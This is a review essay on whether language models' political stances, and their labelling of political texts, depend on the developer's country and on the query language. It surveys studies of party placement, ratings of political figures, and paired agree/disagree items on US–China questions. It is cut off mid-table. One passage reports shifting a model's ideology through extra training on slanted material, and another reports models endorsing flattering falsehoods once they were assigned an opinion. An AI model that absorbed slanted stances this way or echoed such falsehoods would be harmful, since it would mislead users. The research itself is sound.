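# Whether the Political Ideology of Language Model Outputs Depends on Where the Model Was Developed

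## What it means for a language model to express or assign an ideology

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text and writes text in reply to requests. Companies and research institutes in the United States, China, Europe, Russia and the Arab world build these models. People ask them political questions, and researchers use them to sort speeches, news articles and posts by ideology. In both uses, the output may depend on the country where the model was developed.

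Suppose a political scientist uses an American model to label 1,000 speeches from the US House of Representatives and 1,000 from the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament, as left or right. The model labels 50% of the American speeches and 65% of the Polish ones as right (the figures are invented). Polish legislators may really be further right. The model may also mislabel Polish speeches more often than American ones, which could create a gap or hide one, or it may apply an American idea of "right" to Polish politics. A Chinese or French model might have given different percentages. Knowing that the American model gives left-leaning answers to questions about taxes would not show which explanation is correct, because answering a question about taxes and labelling a speech about taxes are different tasks.

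### Stances, labels and placements

A model expresses a stance when its own output supports or opposes something. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) measured stances by having nine models vote on motions from three national parliaments and comparing their votes with the parties' votes. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing, green and social-democratic parties and least with right-conservative and far-right ones.

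A language model assigns an ideology when it labels a text that somebody else wrote, for example as left or right, or with a score such as 7 out of 10. The text contains much of the evidence for the label, but not always enough. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) found that accuracy rose with the number of words in a tweet, and concluded that its models may struggle with very short texts that require background knowledge to interpret.

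In a placement, the model receives only the name of a party or politician and returns a score based on what it learned in training. In *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians*, t'Serstevens, Cerina and Peper (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI, to rate Swedish parties and politicians from -1 (extreme left) to 1 (extreme right). They reasoned that a model trained on vast amounts of text should reflect the average feeling towards a party, including that of ordinary citizens. That may be true, but the average also depends on who wrote the text and when, and a party's position can change after the training data ends.

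The ideology a model expresses can change without changing how it labels the ideology of a text, much as a socialist and a conservative can both recognise a conservative speech. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Given pairs of options, one left and one right, a model picked the left option 70% of the time. The figure fell to 42% after extra training on right-leaning economic material and rose to 86% after training on left-leaning material. Separately, six judge models from six providers labelled the options without seeing the intended answer, with 92% agreement. A model's stance can therefore move a long way on material that models from different companies label consistently. However, the judges were not the retrained models, and telling apart two options written to contrast is easier than labelling a speech that mixes several positions. The result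 shows that stance and labelling are separable in principle, but leaves open whether a strong stance affects harder labelling.

### Left and right in different countries

Political scientists usually split left and right into at least two dimensions. The economic dimension covers taxes, redistribution, public ownership and regulation. The social or cultural dimension covers issues such as immigration, sexual morality and national tradition. European researchers often call the second dimension GAL-TAN, which stands for Green, Alternative, Libertarian versus Traditional, Authoritarian, Nationalist.

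In American party politics, economic and cultural positions mostly line up, so the party of lower taxes is also the party of traditional morality, but in Poland they often do not. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) describes the Polish party PiS and the Hungarian party Fidesz as economically left-leaning members of the radical right, while Poland's Konfederacja combines extreme cultural conservatism with free-market economics. It describes Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht as a far-left party with far-right cultural positions. If a PiS member gives a speech promising family benefits and defending the traditional family, a language model asked to label it "left or right" will still choose one, even though there is no single correct answer.

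Among ordinary citizens, the American pattern of right-wing cultural views going with right-wing economic views is the exception. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) used surveys of 325,802 people in 99 nations to compare three cultural attitudes with two economic ones. Depending on the pair, right-wing cultural views had a statistically significant correlation with right-wing economic views in 7.4% to 20.8% of nations, and with left-wing economic views in 34.0% to 58.0%. The correlations were small (the averages ran from -0.013 to -0.058), so in most places it is hard to predict a person's view on business ownership from their view on immigration. Politicians combine their positions more consistently than voters do, so a single left-right label is probably safer for parliamentary speeches than for social media posts.

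Countries also differ in their lasting political divisions, which political scientists call cleavages. In one classic account, the cleavages of Western Europe arose from struggles between church and state. A newer European cleavage concerns national sovereignty. Rovny and colleagues found that the correlation between parties' positions on the economy and on European integration had fallen to effectively zero by 2024, while the correlation between their positions on immigration and on integration rose from 0.31 in 2014 to 0.53. A speech about the EU's powers is therefore weak evidence of the speaker's economic views, and American politics has no close equivalent to this cleavage from which a model could generalise.

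Political attitudes in China depart further from the Western pattern. In *China's Ideological Spectrum*, Pan and Xu analysed a 50-question online survey that 460,532 people completed between 2012 and 2014. Respondents who favoured authoritarian institutions also tended to favour state intervention in the economy, nationalism and traditional values. In Western terms, support for state intervention is left-wing and most of the other positions are right-wing. The single dimension that best summarised the answers accounted for only about 18% of their variation, so one left-right score would discard most of that variation. The sample was self-selected, which is a weakness, though Pan and Xu reweighted it and checked some results against a nationally representative survey.

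People who agree on what the scale measures can still disagree about where its middle lies. De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, tested this by asking experts in 48 countries to place invented parties on the same scale from 0 to 10. One party "advocates welfare policies within a market economy" and supports social investment in education and health. Experts in North America, particularly the United States, placed it considerably further left than experts in Europe, Latin America, Australia or Israel did, so a programme considered left-wing in the United States can be considered close to the centre in much of Europe.

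Because every expert rated the same invented parties, the researchers could estimate each expert's habits with a simple equation:

Y = α + βX + ε

Here Y is the expert's placement of a party, X is the party's true position, and ε is random error. The shift α is the expert's tendency to place parties too far to one side, and the stretch β is how far the expert spreads parties apart. An expert with no distortion has α = 0 and β = 1. The average shift was -0.14 (leftward) in North America and 0.09 (rightward) in Latin America, or about 17% and 11% of the standard deviation of party positions. The experts' own politics also had a weak effect. Experts at opposite ends of the spectrum differed by about 0.15 in α, with the more right-wing expert placing parties further left.

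Corrected and uncorrected party scores still correlated at 0.992, which is reassuring for broad comparisons. It is less reassuring for narrow ones, such as whether the US Democrats stand left of a European social democratic party, because a correlation across 434 parties mostly reflects the large distances between communists and free-marketeers. The correction moved the Democrats noticeably to the right.

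The cultural dimension may be less comparable across countries. RECENS's *New publication by Ádám Stefkovics and co-authors* (2025) summarises a telephone survey by Gere, Kollár and Stefkovics, in which 30,000 people in 30 European countries placed two individuals on a left-right scale. One was described as leftist and the other as rightist on cultural matters. The average placements, the distance between the two individuals and even their order varied between countries. Some of the difference from the party study may arise because these respondents were members of the public, not experts.

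The definitions in an ideological scale can assume one country's political institutions. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) use five positions from Progressive-Left to Conservative-Right and define the centre as seeking "bipartisan solutions". This definition works in a two-party system but has no obvious meaning in a parliament with ten parties. Paschalides et al. themselves note that the scale would need to be recalibrated for use elsewhere.

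### Party manifestos and expert surveys

To check a model's labels or placements, researchers need a human measurement to compare them with. Two are in common use.

The Manifesto Project analyses the programmes that parties publish before elections. Trained coders split each programme into short statements and assign each statement to one category in a fixed scheme. What a category covers can vary by country. In the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), the category for favourable mentions of "special relationships" covers former colonies for Britain, East Germany for Germany and the rest of Scandinavia for Sweden. *Hierarchical Structured Model for Fine-to-coarse Manifesto Text Analysis* (2018) explains that the project's left-right index, RILE, is the percentage of right-wing statements minus the percentage of left-wing ones.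 If 30% of a programme's statements fall into right-wing categories and 20% into left-wing ones, its score is +10. The list of right-wing and left-wing categories is fixed in advance, so a negative statement about the military counts as left in every country.

Human coders also make errors. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens 2002) includes a test for training coders, but *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* points out that nearly every manifesto is coded only once, by a single coder, and calls misclassification a "serious and systemic problem". In *Manifestos and ideology methodological issues and applications to Latin America*, two teams applied the same protocol to the manifestos of two Brazilian parties and got different left-right positions. When a model's output differs from a manifesto score, the model is not necessarily wrong.

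The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks political scientists to place parties on numerical scales, with separate questions for the economic dimension, GAL-TAN and particular policies. In the 2024 round, 609 experts placed 279 parties in 31 European countries. Rovny and colleagues note that studies using language models to estimate party positions rely on these scores as the standard benchmark. The scores suit party placements well, since experts and models both rate a named party, but they suit individual texts less well. If a member breaks with the party line in a speech, a researcher who gives every speech its party's score will count a correct label on that speech as a mistake.

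### Where a country could leave its mark

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. The resulting base model can continue text but is not yet tuned to answer questions in any particular way. Post-training then shapes its answers, usually with example replies and ratings that reward some replies over others. The country where a model is developed could influence either stage, through the languages and news sources in the pretraining data or through the staff who write the post-training guidelines and the laws they work under. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a strong correlation between the political content of training data and the stances of the resulting models, but cautions that this does not show how much changing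 the data would change those stances.

Developer origin, meaning the country where the organisation behind a model is based, is therefore a rough proxy for data, staff, market and regulation. It is also easy to confuse with the query language, meaning the language of the question or of the text to label. If a Chinese model answers a question in Chinese and an American model answers it differently in English, either the developer or the language could explain the difference. Asking both models the question in both languages separates the two. Testing several models per country is better still, because one Chinese model and one American model may differ for reasons unrelated to their countries.

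The same model can perform differently in different languages. t'Serstevens and colleagues had GPT-4o label the sentiment of Swedish politicians' tweets as positive, neutral or negative, once in the original Swedish with a Swedish instruction and once in English translation with an English instruction. They compared the labels with their own ratings of 500 tweets, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The Swedish version scored 0.696 and the English version 0.575. Machine translation may explain some of the difference, and the task measured sentiment rather than ideology. Still, a language effect of that size could be mistaken for a difference between models developed in different countries.

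The remaining factor is the subject matter of the questions. Two models might give the same answers on pensions and opposite ones on a territorial dispute. The average difference between their answers over fifty questions will then depend heavily on how many concern territory, so one study of these models can report a large difference and another almost none.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree. People's political answers can be quite reliable. *Is there a Political “Left” or “Right” in China?*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that Chinese respondents' answers to the same questions correlated highly a month and a year apart. Models' answers can be less reliable. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the original model chose the left option 61% of the time when the right option came first and 78%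 when the left option came first. Swapping the order changed its choice on 18% of the items.

A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. The classifiers in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* often labelled left-leaning documents "neutral". Running them again would not correct this, because they would err in the same direction each time.

For reliability between raters, many studies report Krippendorff's alpha:

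alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative values mean less than that. The correction for chance matters most when one category is very common. Suppose two raters each label five of 100 texts "left" and the rest "neutral". If they never label the same text "left", alpha is about -0.05, even though they agree on 90% of the texts. For numerical scores, researchers can use a version of alpha that counts 7 against 8 as a smaller disagreement than 2 against 8.

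Models can agree with each other, and so have a high alpha, while labeling texts incorrectly. For example, three models might be asked to label ten speeches as left-wing or right-wing on economic policy alone. Five speeches call for more welfare spending and less immigration, and five call for lower taxes and more immigration. If all three models base their labels on the immigration passages instead, they will label the welfare speeches right-wing and the tax-cutting speeches left-wing. Alpha will be 1 because the models agree on every speech, but all ten labels will be wrong.

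## How models from different countries describe and rate political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, measured the stances of 19 models without asking for their opinions. They asked the models who 3,991 people were and assessed how favourable the answers were. They avoided political questionnaires because small changes in wording can change a model's answers, and because ordinary users rarely ask such questions.

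Six of the models came from American companies, four from China, three from Russia, three from France and Germany, two from the Arab world (Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia) and one from Israel. The researchers questioned each model in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). The people they asked about came from Pantheon, a database of notable figures drawn from Wikipedia. They kept those who were born after 1850, were still alive in 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. More than half were politicians or soldiers, and the rest included activists, judges and the footballer Romelu Lukaku. Westerners, especially Americans, are over-represented.

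### From a description to a score

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), the researchers first entered only "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Snowden is the former contractor who leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013. The preprint includes the full reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. The reply covers his career, the leaks, his flight to Russia, the later changes to surveillance law, and the disagreement over whether he is a hero or a traitor.

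The researchers then opened a new conversation with the same model, presented the description as written by "someone", and asked, "What does the person writing this text likely think about Edward Snowden?" The model had to choose between "very negative", "negative", "neutral", "positive" and "very positive". Claude chose "neutral". In trials, models had often refused when asked outright for a moral evaluation, and they refused less when the text seemed to come from a stranger.

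The researchers used GPT-4o to check each description against Wikipedia, which caught refusals and mistaken identities. For example, Baichuan, a Chinese model, confused one Dmitry Pavlov with the physiologist known for his work with dogs. This check removed 14.26% of the 307,307 responses, and 257,417 remained after two smaller filters. The discarded responses include one in which YandexGPT, a Russian model, answered a question about Hunter Biden by pointing to a web search, and one in which GigaChat, also Russian, changed the subject when it had to rate its description of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. If models refuse most often on people whom their own governments consider sensitive, the remaining data understate the differences between countries.

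The researchers converted each rating to a number from 0 ("very negative") to 1 ("very positive") in steps of 0.25. Snowden, for example, scored 0.5 from Claude in English. To summarise thousands of scores, they gave each person ideological tags. They adapted the Manifesto Project's categories, added tags for attitudes to China and Russia, and had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and mark each of 61 tags as true or false. Snowden's tags included freedom and human rights, a negative view of the United States and a positive view of Russia. The Russia tag probably comes from his Russian citizenship, which is weak evidence of his politics.

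The researchers treated each combination of a model and a language as a separate respondent, so GPT-4o in French and GPT-4o in Russian count as two. For each respondent r and tag t, they computed:

m(r, t) = the average of r's scores for all people with tag t

They then subtracted each respondent's overall average and each tag's overall average, because respondents use the scale differently. Answers in Arabic and Chinese were more positive overall, answers in Russian were the least positive, and the German model Teuken often chose "very negative". But the subtraction makes every result relative. In an invented example, model A gives human-rights campaigners an average of 0.80 and supporters of nationalisation 0.60, while model B gives both groups 0.90. After the subtractions, A's score for the campaigners is +0.05 and B's is -0.05, so B appears less favourable to them than A, although it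 rated them higher.

The researchers reduced each respondent's 61 numbers to a point on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the respondents differ most. The horizontal axis accounts for 54.7% of the variance and the vertical axis for 11.3%, so the map leaves out about a third of it.

### What the comparison found

The researchers describe the horizontal axis as running from progressive pluralism on the left to conservative nationalism on the right. Answers in English, French and Spanish are mostly on the left, and answers in the other three languages are mostly on the right. The vertical axis runs from criticism of China at the bottom to support for a multipolar, free-market world order at the top. Google's Gemini is far to the left, as is Teuken when asked in French or Spanish. Teuken's developers designed it to reflect European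 values better than English-centred models do. Jais and Silma are at the far right.

When the researchers averaged the answers by region, the Arab models differed most from the others. They gave relatively low ratings to people tagged with human rights, peace, equality or minority groups, and relatively high ratings to people tagged with centralisation or involvement in corruption. Western models gave relatively high ratings to people with the human rights, peace, equality and minority tags, and were more critical of people tagged with nationalisation or Marxism. Russian models favoured people tagged with anti-imperialism, nationalisation or Marxism. They also favoured both supporters and critics of the United States, which the researchers call somewhat contradictory. Chinese models gave notably low scores to critics of China.

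Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models asked in Chinese with American models asked in English. The 20 people whom the American models favoured most, relative to the Chinese ones, were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the 20 whom the Chinese models favoured most were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. These 40 people are 1% of the total and were selected because they had the largest gaps, so they are good evidence of which subjects divide the models but not of how large the gap is for a typical politician. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", though they could matter given how many people use these models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

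Models from the same country also differed. Among American models asked in English, Gemini was more favourable than the others to people tagged with progressive values such as inclusion and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was relatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Among Chinese models asked in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured those associated with economic strategy and central planning. Of the Chinese models, these two also differed most in their relative support for the United States and Europe against China and Russia. The researchers suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an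 international one.

These within-country comparisons are the cleanest in the study because the language stays the same. They show that developers in the same country can produce quite different models, so a study that uses Gemini to represent the United States could reach a different conclusion from one that uses Grok.

### Country or language?

The regional averages are harder to interpret, because each region's models answered in a different mix of languages. Jais and Silma answered only in Arabic and English, so half of the Arab average comes from Arabic. The nine American and European models supply 42 combinations of model and language, of which only five are in Arabic. (These counts use the languages that the study lists for each model. They add up to 68 combinations, while the study reports 77, so the exact shares may differ.)

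This mix of languages alone could create a regional difference. If every model gave a certain group of politicians 0.50 in Arabic and 0.60 in any other language, the Arab average would be 0.55 and the Western average about 0.59, even though the developer's country had no effect. All 19 models answered in English, so comparing the regions in English alone would have solved the problem, but the study does not report those averages.

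The comparison between China and the United States has the same weakness to a greater degree, because the developer and the language change together. The researchers present it as illustrating their combined effect. They had the data to separate the effects of developer and language, since all four Chinese models also answered in English and four of the American models also answered in Chinese.

The map offers some evidence that language is not the whole explanation. The researchers place Jais and Silma at the far right of the map, and they don't limit this placement to the models' Arabic answers. But these two models have 30 billion and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), while the largest American model in the study has 405 billion. Some of what looks like an Arab worldview could be due to the models' smaller size.

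The journal version is more cautious about this than the preprint and calls language and region "closely intertwined". Dolan's summary says that models from Arabic-speaking countries often favour free-market figures, but Buyl and colleagues report that preference for answers in Arabic, including those from American, European and Chinese models.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers publish too little about how they build their models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, propose state media in the training data as a cause, and Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, proposes post-training. The word "creators" in the title of Buyl and colleagues' study therefore goes beyond its evidence, which links stances to models and languages but does not show that any developer's views produced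 them.

### A model scoring its own text

Every score in the study depends on both how a model describes a person and how it labels that description. If a Chinese and an American model wrote equally warm descriptions of a Chinese leader, but the Chinese model labeled its description "positive" and the American model labeled its own "neutral", their scores would differ because of the labels alone. Labeling can also hide a real difference in the writing, because a model that usually writes in a flattering tone may label flattering text "neutral".

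The differences between models from different countries probably come more from how they write descriptions than from how they label text, because the models tend to agree closely when they judge identical statements. This study cannot confirm that, however. Differences in the writing reflect stance and need not affect how a model labels other people's speech, whereas differences in labelling would.

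Buyl and colleagues considered having a single model rate all the descriptions instead, but rejected this because that model's ideology would affect every score unpredictably. This objection is weaker when the aim is to compare the models' descriptions, because a single model would apply the same bias to all of them, although it might misread some styles or languages more than others. The researchers also considered having every model rate every description. They agreed that this could help separate differences in how models write descriptions from differences in how they rate them, but decided that it would cost too much and complicate the statistics.

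A smaller version would have been feasible. If all 19 models rated all 19 descriptions of each of 200 people in English, the researchers would need 19 × 19 × 200 = 72,200 ratings, less than a quarter of the number of responses they collected. They could then measure stance by comparing the average rating each model received as a writer, and labelling by comparing the average rating each model gave as a judge.

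### How far to trust the tags

Another weakness is that GPT-4 assigned all the tags, and the researchers only spot-checked them. The preprint stated that tagging errors reduce the statistical significance of the findings. The journal version states that they do not, because every model is evaluated with the same tags, and adds that biased tagging only affects which patterns the study can find. For random errors, the preprint seems closer to the truth, because putting the wrong people into a group makes real differences between models harder to detect.

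Systematic errors in the tags could distort the results more. GPT-4, an American model, assigned the tags from English Wikipedia, and the researchers acknowledge that this may build in a Western view of who stands for peace or who is corrupt. If English-language sources describe a person favorably, GPT-4 may be more likely to tag that person with "peace". Western models, trained largely on similar sources, would then rate people tagged with "peace" highly, and part of the result would be circular. The finding about Hong Kong politicians and Chinese activists is more secure than the findings about peace or corruption because it comes from lists of individual people, which do not use the tags.

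The journal version has the same main results as the preprint, but calls the scores "sentiment" instead of "moral assessments". The new term is better, because a favourable description of a general may be about his competence rather than his morals. The journal version also adds that the researchers sent all their requests from a server in Belgium, so any provider that adjusts its answers to the user's location may have given them its European version.

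### Whether a neutral model is possible

Buyl and colleagues argue that what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology, so they deny that their results show some models to be biased and others neutral. They draw on the philosophers Michel Foucault, Antonio Gramsci and Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe holds that a democracy should let opposing views compete openly rather than suppress the conflict in the name of neutrality. The researchers conclude that laws requiring neutral models would invite political abuse, because somebody in power would have to define "neutral". They prefer rules that make developers disclose their design choices and that prevent a few companies from dominating the market. De Bie compares this to press freedom, where democracies accept that journalism reflects values and protect a variety of newspapers.

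The philosophical argument against neutrality is persuasive for descriptions of people. A short biography of Snowden has to include some facts and omit others, and no formula determines whether the espionage charges or the surveillance programmes deserve more space. The researchers also present their results as empirical support for the argument, which is less convincing. The results show only that the models differ, which they could do even if a neutral description existed, so the case against neutrality has to rest on the philosophy.

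Labels can still be wrong, whatever one thinks about neutrality. For example, a model that labels a speech for higher taxes as a speech against them has made an error.

### Rating leaders and countries directly

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of self-scored text by asking four models for ratings directly. The models were GPT-4o and Grok from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. In March 2025, each rated six leaders, six countries or regions and the United Nations from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The researchers collected between 1,200 and 10,000 answers from each model, enough to estimate its average rating precisely, but they tested only one model from China and one from France.

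All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. The three Western models rated Xi Jinping negatively, while DeepSeek rated him favourably on domestic policy and international relations and slightly below neutral on human rights. DeepSeek also rated Putin, China and Russia higher than the Western models did. Buyl and colleagues likewise found that Chinese models are relatively favourable to Chinese and Russian leaders.

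Other results show that models do not always favour their own side. DeepSeek consistently rated Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest of all the countries and regions. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok was very favourable to Zelenskyy, although Musk had criticised him. Chang and colleagues distinguish how a model ranks leaders from how its ratings compare with those of other models. DeepSeek favours Xi only in that it rates him higher than other models do. Buyl and colleagues also report their results in relative terms, so a Chinese model could look strongly pro-China in their charts and still rate several Western leaders above Xi.

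Chang and colleagues also put the questions to DeepSeek and GPT-4o in simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, and in traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese, and rated Xi especially high in simplified Chinese. GPT-4o's ratings changed with the language in broadly similar ways, but it rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did. Both models answered in the same languages, so language alone cannot explain this difference.

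In a further experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o and DeepSeek to hold a given opinion of a leader and then asked how far they agreed with false statements, such as that Putin rides bears. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods. Their agreement with hostile falsehoods changed less consistently, and DeepSeek's rejection of a rumour that Xi was under house arrest hardly changed. An opinion assigned in the instructions can therefore affect a model's judgements of fact, but the experiment does not show that the milder stance a model has by default would do the same.

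### Asking for role models

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to name role models for 222 nationalities, in English and in Mandarin. They used this indirect question because preferences are harder to uncover with openly political ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the political figures the models named as democratic or authoritarian, using data on the political system in which each had been active. Authoritarian figures made up 35.9% of the political role models in English and 42.0% in Mandarin. The authoritarian figures included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad.

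Grouping the eight models by country gives these average shares of authoritarian figures:

| Country of developer | Models | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 35.4% | 42.9% |
| China | 2 | 33.6% | 41.8% |
| France | 1 | 42.9% | 37.7% |

The Chinese models named a slightly smaller share of authoritarian figures than the American models did in both English and Mandarin. Switching from English to Mandarin raised the share by about eight percentage points in both groups, so language mattered much more than the developer's country. The same switch lowered the share for the small French model, Ministral-8B.

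A high share of authoritarian role models does not necessarily mean approval. A model has few democratic politicians to name from a country that has never been a democracy, and for countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the political role models were authoritarian. Models also seem to take "role model" to mean "important person". In a smaller trial with 20 countries, defining a role model as a force for good cut DeepSeek's authoritarian share in English from 33.3% to 18.8%. The same definition barely changed the share for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in Mandarin, which went from 63.6% to 66.7%.

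The same researchers also asked the models 39 questions about each leader of 197 countries, on topics such as honesty and handling of the economy, and averaged the answers on a scale from -1 to 1. In English, the five American models and the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, gave authoritarian leaders almost the same average score (-0.05 and -0.03). In Mandarin, the averages rose to 0.06 for the American models and 0.12 for the Chinese ones. The Chinese models did not favor authoritarian leaders in general, since in both languages they placed Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus among their five lowest-rated leaders.

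Xi was an exception. DeepSeek and Qwen both rated him among their five highest leaders in both languages. Of the six Western models, only Claude placed him in its top five, and only in Mandarin, and it had given usable answers to just 17 of the 39 questions about him. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree with Buyl and colleagues that language changes a model's stance, and with Chang and colleagues that Chinese models are unusually favourable to China's own leader. But they found no comparable difference between Chinese and American models over authoritarian politicians in general, so a study's choice of politicians can determine whether it finds an effect of the developer's country.

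## What forced-choice questions show once the tendency to agree is removed

The studies of political figures inferred a model's stance from descriptions, ratings and lists. A more direct method is to ask the model whether it agrees with a political statement, but a single answer can mislead. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. They call this acquiescence and estimate its effect at around 10%. If a model agrees that the United States does more than China to keep Asia stable, a second question is needed to check whether it would agree just as readily that China does more.

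Models can also lean towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models the same questions about legal texts in several forms. In one form the model chose between two labels, and in another it answered yes or no to whether the first label was correct. GPT-4o chose the second label for 37% of the English texts, but answered "no", which implies the second label, for 63%. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" whatever it implies.

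Braun's counts better fit the slightly different explanation that models tend to reject whatever the question proposes. When Braun asked GPT-4o whether it disagreed with the first label, consistent answers would have been "no" for 63% of the texts, but it answered "no" for only 43%. In German and Polish, the five models showed no common pattern. A comparison of answers in two languages can therefore pick up differences in answering habits as well as in stance.

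### Asking every question in both directions

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the tendency to agree by pairing every statement with its reverse. The statement about Taiwan is that a formal US commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve stability in the Taiwan Strait than to undermine it. The reverse is that the commitment would do more to undermine stability than to preserve it. The model must choose "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" or "strongly disagree".

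Each answer receives a score from -2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). Agreeing with the original Taiwan statement scores +1 and agreeing with its reverse scores -1, while the "strongly" options count double. Where the original statement favours China, as it does for the South China Sea, the researchers switch the signs. If O is the score on the original statement and R is the score on the reverse, then:

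net bias = (O + R) ÷ 2

swing = |O - R| ÷ 2

Net bias measures the stance that remains after the reversal, and swing measures how far the score depends on the direction of the question. Four possible pairs of answers to the Taiwan statements show how this works:

| Answers | O | R | Net bias | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both | +1 | -1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disagrees with both | -1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
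| Agrees with the original, disagrees with the reverse | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Strongly agrees with the original, agrees with the reverse | +2 | -1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

Guey and colleagues illustrate the method with Mistral Small, a French model, and Alibaba's Qwen. Both have a swing of 0.22, but Mistral's net bias is +0.045, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while Qwen's is -0.73. They conclude that the two models are equally prone to agree, but that Mistral is neutral and Qwen is biased towards China.

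The conclusion about Qwen is sound, but the equal swings are misleading. Raw agreement, the average answer before any signs are switched, is +1.22 for Mistral and -0.54 for Qwen, so Mistral usually agreed and Qwen leaned towards disagreeing. Their swings match because the researchers averaged the scores over seven subjects before calculating the swings. Four of the original statements favour the United States and three favour China, so a tendency to agree raises the score on four subjects and lowers it on three, and most of the effect cancels out. A model that answered "agree" to all 14 statements would have a swing of 1 on every subject but only 0.14 overall. Calculated subject by subject, the average swing would be at least 1.22 for Mistral and at least 0.54 for Qwen.

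Net bias avoids this problem because it balances each statement with its reverse. But it still doesn't show that Mistral is neutral. A model that agrees with two contradictory statements has not taken a middle position, and its answers are weak evidence of the position it would take in another format. Mistral's average also combines opposing scores of +0.45 on Taiwan and -0.46 on the South China Sea.

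### Developer, language and subject

The 2026 revision of the study covers five Chinese models (DeepSeek, Qwen, ByteDance's Seed, MiniMax and GLM), five American ones (GPT-5.3, GPT-4o-mini, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and Mistral. The researchers asked each model about seven subjects in English and Mandarin. They gave each model every version of every statement 64 times, with randomly varied instructions before and after the statement. That makes 11 × 7 × 2 × 2 × 64 = 19,712 responses.

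The Chinese models had an average net bias of -0.746 and the American models +0.12. All five Chinese models were on China's side of zero, from GLM at -0.35 to DeepSeek at -1.19. The American models fell on both sides of zero, from Gemini at -0.28 to GPT-4o-mini at +0.52. After correction for the number of tests, only four models differed significantly from zero, all of them Chinese.

All 11 models moved towards China's side when asked in Mandarin, by between 0.49 and 1.32, with an average of 0.837. To check whether any foreign language would have this effect, Guey and colleagues repeated the questions in Portuguese. The average shift was only 0.12, and three models did not move towards China. The researchers suspect that Chinese-language text in the training data causes the Mandarin shift, but their design cannot test this.

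The study lists scores by model, subject and language, so readers can compare Chinese and American models within a single language, a comparison that Buyl and colleagues did not report. In English, the Chinese models average -0.22 and the American models about +0.47. In Mandarin, the averages are -1.27 and about -0.23. The gap is therefore about 0.69 in English and 1.04 in Mandarin, and language alone cannot explain either figure.

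A single model can also shift the English averages considerably. DeepSeek scored -0.90 in English, while the other four Chinese models scored between -0.16 and +0.10. Seed and GLM showed little sign of a pro-Chinese stance when asked these questions in English, but a clear one in Mandarin.

Part of the language effect may be a difference in emphasis. On Taiwan, Grok's score moved from +1.01 in English to +1.70 in Mandarin, and on alternatives to the dollar it moved from -1.00 to -1.64. Both scores moved further from zero, which suggests that Grok chose the "strongly" options more often in Mandarin. Reversing the statements cancels a tendency to agree but not a tendency to answer emphatically. Emphasis cannot explain the whole effect, since Grok also switched sides on American sanctions over Xinjiang, where its score went from +0.63 to -1.65.

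The gap between Chinese and American models varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dollar and BRICS | -1.02 | -1.16 | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | -0.39 | -0.77 | 0.38 |
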